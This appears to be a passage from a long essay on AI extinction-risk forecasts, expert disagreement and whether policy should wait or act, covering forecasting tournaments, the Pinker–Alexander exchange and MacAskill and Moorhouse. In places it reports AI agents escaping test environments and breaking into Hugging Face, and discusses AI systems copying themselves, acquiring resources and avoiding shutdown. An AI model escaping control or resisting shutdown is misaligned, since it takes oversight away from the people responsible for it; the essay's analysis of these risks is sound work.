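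Narayanan and Kapoor take their first premise from liberal political theory and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm people and companies that benefit from open models. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides, because Narayanan and Kapoor also need to justify their own prediction that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is reasonable for rules with serious downsides, but it assumes that having no rule needs no defence, and people exposed to a technology they never agreed to could dispute that.

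The third premise seems to be the best supported. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and even Greece's possible exit from the euro resembled other broken agreements. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. The worried participants started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Both comparisons are defensible, but they lead to very different estimates, and no data can show which to use.

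The essay compares the theory behind AI forecasts with the theory behind asteroid forecasts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large it must be to ruin harvests worldwide. The best-known calculations for AI rest on a much shakier assumption, that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if true, this would not help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of AI. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, even staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, concluded that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably anticipate breakthroughs in AI.

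The argument about track records is mathematical. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never goes below 1%. For an event with a true probability p below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)². If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's average disadvantage over all events is

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

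Luck changes scores by far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that F is better, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

This shows that track records cannot distinguish people who say 1% from people who say one in a million. The problem is smaller for estimates like 20%. If someone gave 50 separate events a 20% chance each and none of them happened, she would look badly calibrated, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 70,000 if she were right. Nobody can check a 20% estimate of extinction because we lack comparable events, so here the fifth premise depends on the third.

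Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments acting on these particular estimates. Some replies to their essay overlooked this distinction. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no set of past cases.

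Hickman (2024), who was a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, made a more practical reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman thinks that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy. According to a summary of the piece, these probabilities complement scenario planning and let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also welcome forecasts of AI milestones, which people can eventually check. The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting extinction, and there is now some evidence on that.

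Another reader of the essay objected that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. With asteroids, it can compare acting with doing nothing, but with AI it is hard even to describe doing nothing, because companies routinely make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. Even if a legislature knew that the risk was exactly 10%, it still would not know whether a particular audit rule was worth having. This objection seems at least as serious as the one about reliability, and it has received less attention in the exchange.

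### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion brings such estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions, mostly about geopolitics, that resolve within about two years. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000.

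The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it offered money for persuasive arguments, accurate answers to shorter-term questions, and predictions of what other participants would say (a method called reciprocal scoring). At the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

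In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, which is safer when no result could embarrass them for decades. In support of this explanation, the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

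The tournament had weaknesses that could also explain the result. According to comments on the institute's announcement, about half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, complained that discussion was spread over 59 questions and that he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander doubted that participants could absorb an unfamiliar argument in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics.

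### Eight weeks on one question

The second study, by Rosenberg and colleagues, addressed most of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. It chose them because they disagreed strongly and others considered them good at explaining their views.

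The study ran through April and May 2023. Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's position. The sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

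| | Tournament, 2022 | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 experts and superforecasters | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants |
| Duration | About four months of discussion | Eight weeks |
| Incentives | Money for persuasion, accuracy and predicting others | Hourly pay |
| Question about AI | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 |
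| Medians before discussion | Not materially different from the final ones | Sceptics 0.10%, concerned 25% |
| Medians after discussion | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |

The discussion contributed little even to the small movement towards agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing mistake.

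Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. The sceptics knew the arguments that nobody could yet make powerful AI pursue human goals and that competition made companies careless. The concerned participants knew the arguments that extinction would require many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is very hard. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and summarising a view is a fairly low standard for understanding it.

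This is evidence against the hope that a slower debate would bring people closer to agreement. The participants had time, money, moderators and a single subject, which people debating AI in public rarely have, and the medians still differed by a factor of more than 150. But with only 22 people, a few individuals can move a median. The institute also picked people with firm, well-rehearsed opinions, who are probably the hardest to persuade. Most voters have not thought about the subject for long and may respond to discussion quite differently.

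The discussion did clarify what the disagreement was about. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider range of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. But they differed by centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

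Several of the sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policy. Anyone who compared only the figures for 2100 would have missed this and probably assumed that the sceptics thought AI harmless.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what evidence before 2030 would reduce the disagreement. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said that demonstrations of this kind would persuade them more than theory would, while the concerned participants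 would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one.

The 5% refers to one question at a time, and the institute did not ask how people would react to several surprises together. The escapes from test environments disclosed in summer 2026 are a related kind of evidence, so asking the same 22 people again would be informative. Another good predictor of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did. The researchers think people are more likely to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to defer to their friends.

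### The sceptics' record

Sceptics, who often accuse those who warn about AI of making untestable predictions, have done badly on some of their own predictions that have now been tested. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's 2022 forecasts with what happened on the 38 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred.

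In 2022 the experts also underestimated progress, though by less. They gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance and the four results an average chance of 24.6%. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. But both groups of 2022 forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world had achieved by 2024.

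Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The questions about AI are few and closely related, so the four misses count as fewer than four independent failures. Still, anyone told in 2022 that such results were very unlikely was given an overconfident forecast.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so being wrong about mathematics is little reason to think someone is also wrong about extinction. Hickman and the Princeton authors disagree on this point, and the evidence so far favours the Princeton authors. The adversarial collaboration offers a possible explanation for the missing link. Its sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, and their low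 risk estimates rested largely on doubts that it would want to kill everyone or be able to. Faster progress weakens some of their reasons for calm, especially the belief that society will have a long time to adapt, but it is not evidence about what such systems will want.

### Each side's charge against the other

A public exchange in autumn 2026 shows how people mix up these two questions. Social media posts by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker provoked Scott Alexander to challenge him to a debate on AI. Pinker declined to appear in person because he thought live debates were confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He wrote an open letter with four arguments instead. In his reply, Alexander agreed about live debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

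Pinker first argues, as Alexander quotes him, that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. On this view, the forecasters are overconfident because they extrapolate a quantity that does not exist.

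Alexander replied that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much. In 2022, for example, models failed to add one trophy to two. Each time, the next generation overcame the problem. Alexander also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He concludes that each generation will probably beat the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability.

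The evidence supports Alexander on whether AI will keep improving. Extending the trend, which is close to the rule he recommends, produced better predictions than the institute's forecasters did. But rising benchmark scores do not show how a system could run experiments faster than the physical world allows, so part of Pinker's argument still stands. They also do not support any particular probability of extinction. In 2023 Alexander estimated that probability at 33%, and after reading the tournament's results he lowered it to between 20% and 25%, which he described as the lowest his intuition would go. He was candid about relying on intuition, but confidence in benchmark trends is not a reason to trust his estimate.

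Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, members of a Boston University laboratory who disagree with one another about AI, accuse both sides of the debate of overconfidence. They start with company leaders. Elon Musk said early in 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these men mostly believe their own hype, which also benefits them.

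Most of the essay is about the critics, particularly academics, writers and artists whose work AI threatens. It argues that fear and anger lead them to accept weak arguments, and gives the claim that chatbots harm the environment as an example. By its figures, a year of heavy use causes about 11 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American. The essay takes the industry's future growth more seriously, but it says critics speak about that growth with more confidence than the evidence supports.

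Kumar and colleagues examine the critics' arguments separately from the critics' motives. Their comparison is effective against guilt about asking a chatbot a question, but much less effective against worry about the next hundred data centres. They end by listing mass death and extinction among the concerns that deserve serious attention, but give no probability for either.

### Waiting or acting

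Nearly everyone in this dispute admits to being uncertain, then uses that uncertainty to argue for the policy they favour. Opponents of regulation say that governments should wait for evidence before restricting anything, while people who fear superintelligence say that companies should wait for evidence before building it. Uncertainty about the risk therefore cannot by itself show whether to delay regulation or development.

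A simple calculation shows when the uncertainty matters. A measure is worth its cost C if

s · p · L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, s is the share of that probability that the measure removes, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. With the sceptics' 0.12%, it is worth having if it costs less than 0.012% of the loss. With the concerned group's 20%, it is worth having up to 2%. Below the lower limit both groups should support the measure, and above the upper limit both should reject it. Only between the two does the choice depend on who is right about the probability.

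The formula can also mislead. Some people count every future generation in L, which lets almost any measure pass, however costly or unlikely to work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that God exists. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* sets a condition that would prevent the worst abuses. Before acting on such a calculation, people should be confident that the probability is at least some minimum and check whether other hypotheses have equally large stakes. A ban on advanced AI might raise some other risk, and the same formula would then count against the ban.

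Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty applies in both directions asked why governments should not also insist on policies that help if the risk is high. Together, these conditions favour fairly cheap measures such as outside testing and incident reporting. On present evidence, they make it much harder to justify a long ban or a promise never to regulate. Nor do these conditions support waiting for the experts to agree. How much people can learn by waiting depends on the question, and participants expected a leading test to remove about a twentieth of their disagreement about extinction risk by 2030. Somebody also has to run that test, and the sceptics said that this kind of evidence could change their minds.

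## The argument that there is no time for slow debate

Waiting for better evidence only makes sense if the evidence comes while people can still act on it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that it will. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to last until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives.

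Many others who fear superintelligence reason in much the same way. Written out, their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future may arrive within a few years.
2. Some of the possible outcomes are irreversible.
3. The chance to influence those outcomes ends before they happen, perhaps well before.
4. Ordinary public deliberation takes longer than the time left.

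They conclude that society must act before it has finished deliberating.

### The people who say time is short

Geoffrey Hinton has given one of the shortest deadlines. At a closed briefing in September 2026, members of Congress asked him how long they had to act. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". As part of his evidence, he said that people used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and that many researchers now expect it in a few.

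Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on November 22, 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him arguing that AI models no longer lack intelligence, only specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. His argument drew partly on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician believed he had found with the company's Claude models. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he reasons that AI research demands much less intellect than such a proof, so AI should soon be able to do that research too. But Common Dreams reported that nobody had yet verified the proof. Even if it is correct, the gaps Wang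 lists could take a long time to close, because experiments need hardware and days or weeks of running time however clever the experimenter is.

In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) takes his dates from others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, but adds his own account of what has to happen first. He argues that nobody has a convincing plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that even if someone finds one, a world without human labour would need large redistributive policies "well in advance".

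Most of these people want a quick decision to slow the technology, which would leave more time for every other decision. Tom Reed, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked Irving when the right moment to slow down would be, and Irving answered "already". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks companies should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Will Fithian, the statistician who re-analysed METR's tasks, replied to Wang that companies should stop training new frontier models so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". For all three, the shortage of time is a reason to hurry the decision to slow down, but a much weaker reason to hurry other decisions.

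### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Carmakers had designed engines for the high-octane fuel that lead made cheap, so removing it meant altering engines and refineries.

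People who argue from urgency stress how hard late changes are, but the other half of the dilemma weakens their case, because lawmakers who act early act in ignorance. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They would rather reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient to surprises. Irving accepts that the ignorance will last but would pause anyway.

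Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. This favours a pause with an expiry date over a permanent ban. It also counts against building a system that nobody could switch off, because that decision would be among the hardest to correct.

### What can wait and what cannot

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most careful account of which decisions people have to make early. They imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into ten years. They estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, research as a whole would speed up enormously.

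People and institutions would not speed up along with technology. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the effect to technology advancing at its usual rate while everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They then consider the objection that we should prepare only for alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them for us. They agree that some work can wait, but argue that much of it cannot.

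| Kind of problem | Can it wait? | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI will soon do far better | Yes | Early effort adds little | Searching for new drugs by hand |
| Technologies likely to appear late | Mostly | Help from AI will probably come first | Nanotechnology |
| Problems that arrive before AI can help | No | The damage may be done by then | A small group uses AI to seize a government |
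| Rules that set precedents | No | Early norms can last for decades | The main space treaty has hardly changed in nearly 60 years |
| Measures with long lead times | No | Treaties, training and terms of office take years even with AI advice | Who leads governments and AI companies when superintelligence arrives |
| Bargains between rivals | No | The winner has no reason to share once it has won | The United States and China agree to share the benefits |

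Rivals have a reason to agree to share resources before they know who will win. Suppose a country can have either a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources or a 20% chance of having all of them. The average share is the same, but most countries should prefer the guarantee, because each further gain matters less to someone who already has a lot. If the value of a share x is √x, for example, the guarantee is worth √0.2, about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. A country that has already won has a share worth 1, so it would keep everything rather than accept 0.45. MacAskill and Moorhouse call not knowing who will win a veil of ignorance, after the idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know what position they will hold. Early ignorance makes a good decision possible here, although Collingridge treated it as an obstacle to good decisions.

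People can also influence the help that superintelligence eventually gives. Officials who handle sensitive material often cannot use the best AI models, and changing the procurement rules early would give them good advice sooner. Companies are already choosing whether their models flatter users or challenge them, and that behavior may carry over to much stronger systems. People could also postpone some problems. For instance, an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system would leave time to think about who should own what lies there.

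All this depends on an intelligence explosion, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is more likely than not this century and may begin within a decade. They argue that much of the preparation would waste little if no explosion comes, and that waiting for clear signs of one would be like trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke. Their point about precedents seems weaker. The space treaty may have lasted because hardly anyone could exploit resources in space, so such a norm might not survive once following it means giving up a fortune.

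Most of the urgent tasks, such as negotiating treaties and training people, take a long time. A shortage of time is a reason to start them earlier rather than to rush them.

### When decisive systems might arrive

Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
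| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | The first general AI system | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
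| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, on the same condition |

The Metaculus figures are medians that give recent forecasts more weight. Its "weakly general" system only has to pass a few older tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game. Its "first general AI system" must also pass robotics tests and pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine. The institute's definition requires AI to beat most professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so falling short in a single occupation would delay the date.

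An intelligence explosion could start before AI meets any of these definitions, because AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at law or robotics might be enough to start one. That explains part of the gap between Kokotajlo and the experts. The rest is real disagreement, and the institute has said its median expert appears to underestimate progress.

Also, not all forecasts have moved in the direction Hinton described. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for the first general system moved later by more than two years. Hinton was talking about researchers, so he may still be right about them. The July figure also predates that autumn's warnings.

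The first premise requires only that such systems could arrive soon. A forecaster whose median is 2050 could still give a 10% chance to the next five years, which is plenty if everyone's life is at stake. Several of the people who warn about timing acknowledge that it is uncertain. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years but, according to Reed, readily allows that it could take 10 to 20. In *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz says we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year if trends continue, and adds, "We also might not." In *The Problem* (August 2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Uncertainty this wide supports preparing for an early arrival, but not a deadline of one year.

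### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first premise for a different reason. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. They agree that AI will transform society, but Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that this will take decades because so many things have to go right between a new capability and its effects. Neither faster progress in the laboratory nor a disappointing model settles whether this view is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggested that readers who came round to their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it.

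In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct unless some future discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that in turn builds better AI. Two months later he explained why he thought this was still far off. Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan objected that handing a task to AI does not automate the whole process, that automating the process does not guarantee faster progress, and that faster progress is not yet self-improvement. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

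Later evidence weakens one of these steps. METR's November report attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI. If that is right, automation has already sped up progress at one company. But people at Anthropic still direct the work, so this is not yet the closed loop that Narayanan has in mind.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* makes the more basic objection that AI could have gradual effects and still be unlike any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks also apply mainly to organisations that want something useful from AI. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does not have to wait for any of this. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that AI will change jobs and economic growth gradually, but much weaker evidence that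 attacks or loss of control would develop slowly.

Narayanan takes the second danger seriously. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they supervise enough of the process, and that fully autonomous self-improvement could end that control. He would regulate such self-improvement directly instead of limiting computing power. Someone who expects change over decades and someone who fears extinction within ten years could therefore agree to watch for the same event and to have rules ready before it happens.

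### When the chance to act ends

Extinction is irreversible, but most decisions about AI are much easier to undo. Colorado repealed its AI law, for example, and the EU postponed duties it had already enacted. Other outcomes are reversible only in theory. A small group that had used AI to take over a country could give up power, but it would have little reason to, and it would control the systems that might otherwise have removed it. The second premise therefore justifies haste only for decisions affecting outcomes that cannot be undone in practice, and a rule on labelling AI-generated images is probably not such a decision.

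It is harder to say when the chance to act ends. Häggström describes a podcast conversation in which a Swedish newspaper editor listed the political and commercial obstacles to changing course and concluded that it was too late. Häggström replied that superintelligence does not exist yet, so people can still choose not to create it. On this view, the chance lasts until somebody builds superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that different chances end at different times. For instance, machine-learning researchers can influence companies today by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

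In the reported remarks, Hinton did not say which chance would be gone after a year. If September 2027 passed without a disaster, it would be hard to tell whether he had been wrong or the chance had gone without anyone noticing. A warning tied to an event, such as the first time an AI system improves its successor without human direction, would be easier to test and to act on.

### Thinking before the emergency

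Whether ordinary deliberation takes too long depends on three lengths of time. The fourth premise holds if

D + L > T

where D is the time people need to deliberate, L is the time they need to turn the result into a working rule, and T is the time until the chance to act ends. The EU AI Act's 40 months are far too long if T is Hinton's one year, but they fit three times into the ten years at the upper end of Irving's range. The eight months that the EU needed to amend the Act would fit even into Hinton's year. The premise is therefore true of a large new statute on the shortest deadline, and false of many smaller decisions on the longer ones.

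The formula also assumes that deliberation starts only when the emergency does. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, questions this in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). Her main concern is nuclear weapons, which allow a president to start a war in minutes without consulting anyone. She argues that governments use emergencies to persuade citizens to stop thinking, but that people handle emergencies well if they have thought about them beforehand.

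One of Scarry's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A bystander who finds someone without a pulse has no time to debate what to do, but can act at once because doctors spent years working out the steps and the bystander has practised them. Scarry also cites parts of rural Canada, where neighbours agree in advance on how they will help one another in a disaster, and Switzerland, which built enough shelters during the cold war to protect nearly its whole population from nuclear attack. She defends the rule in the US Constitution that Congress must declare war, because it forces leaders to deliberate when they least want to.

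The resuscitation example transfers poorly to AI because doctors could learn from many thousands of cardiac arrests, while nobody has seen a superintelligence escape control. The Swiss shelters are a closer comparison, since the Swiss prepared in detail for a nuclear war that had never happened. A comparable plan for AI would settle in advance what counts as an alarm and who must do what in response. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose raising the alarm when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They argue that without an agreed point, each advance may look modest and nobody will ever declare an emergency. Measuring that share would require figures that currently belong to the AI companies.

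Scarry's examples also needed years of preparation, which the public may not have. But AI, unlike a cardiac arrest, is not a sudden emergency. Turing gave his warning in 1951, and specialists have discussed much of the problem since. There are still no agreed procedures that non-specialists know and have practised, which is the part of preparation Scarry cares about most.

### Who gains from urgency

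Others share James O'Sullivan's suspicion that some people benefit from a sense of urgency. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares the promises of AI companies with those he has heard as a long-time supporter of fusion energy. He argues that such promises attract money for quick wins and deprive the harder engineering of it. He adds that talk of imminent superintelligence gives people an excuse to neglect problems such as climate change, on the theory that AI will soon solve them.

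Wang's post is open to a similar charge. Fithian pointed out that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that the government should intervene. In a second post, Wang praised Meta's safety record and said the company had delayed its Muse model for months. An author who gives a warning like this looks responsible while asking nothing specific of his employer. Fithian advised people to stop taking their cues from the AI industry in public debate.

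The motive behind a warning does affect how much it counts as evidence. In Bayesian terms, a warning should change someone's odds by the factor

P(warning | time is short) / P(warning | time is not short)

If an executive would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, the two probabilities are equal, the factor is 1, and listeners should believe what they believed before he spoke. They would be wrong to conclude that there is plenty of time, because a factor of 1 neither raises nor lowers the odds. The same test applies to people who gain from calm. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so listeners should be as skeptical of Jensen Huang's reassurances as of Wang's alarm.

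Not everyone who gains from urgency wants the same thing. A company might use it to raise money, while a safety researcher might use it to argue for a pause. Others argue that time is short because China will build superintelligence if America does not, and they want development to go faster.

Evidence that does not depend on anyone's word is worth more here. A DT Next columnist writes in *Loss of control* that he had thought it premature, or even scaremongering, to write about AI as a threat to human survival. He changed his mind in summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported a sophisticated attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, so the story did not begin as an AI company's publicity. The break-in is good evidence that developers can lose control of the agents they are testing, but it is much weaker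 evidence about whether Congress has one year left or ten.

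## What delay costs and what waiting is worth

Both sides of the dispute about AI say that delay leads to deaths, but they often mean different delays. Delaying a rule lets companies go on building and selling, so people suffer any harm the rule would have prevented, while delaying the technology denies people any good it would have done. Reducing one of these harms often increases the other. Suppose a new model can diagnose illnesses but sometimes makes dangerous mistakes. During another year of argument over testing rules, patients would get both the diagnoses and the mistakes. A year's halt to new models would prevent the mistakes but also deny patients the diagnoses.

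A delay in making rules can also delay the use of the technology. A hospital may refuse to use the model until the law settles who is liable for its errors.

### Red flags and speed limits

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) argued bluntly against slowing AI: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the passage reproduced in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. He calls it a form of murder to block AI that would have prevented such deaths.

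The word "any" makes the claim too strong, because slowing a system leads to more deaths only if the system would have saved more people than it killed. Fortune (2023) also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That was a fair question at the time, but people such as Paul Christiano have since called for slowing frontier models in general, which would affect medicine wherever researchers rely on those models.

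Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. According to the Crooked Timber blog post *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), Parliament passed the laws because steam engines on farm roads might scare horses. It dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, and repealed the remaining restrictions in 1896, when England had a few dozen cars at most.

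A later delay, over speed limits, was deadlier. Drivers largely ignored Britain's early limits, and the country abolished them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely a tenth of households owned a car. In 1935 Britain introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, this time enforced by police, and within a year deaths fell by about 700, or more than 10%. Compulsory driving tests began the same year, so the fall wasn't due to the limit alone.

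Britain kept its cars and made them much safer, and many supporters of AI regulation hope to do the same with AI. But Britain could count its road deaths every year and correct a mistake after four years. People who fear superintelligence doubt that they would get the chance to correct one.

### Lives that have not begun

The largest estimates of the loss from delay count people who do not exist yet. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagined a civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

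This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. If a civilisation could last T years, a delay of d years loses roughly d/T of its future, while an extra probability Δp of extinction loses Δp of it. The two losses are equal when

d = Δp · T

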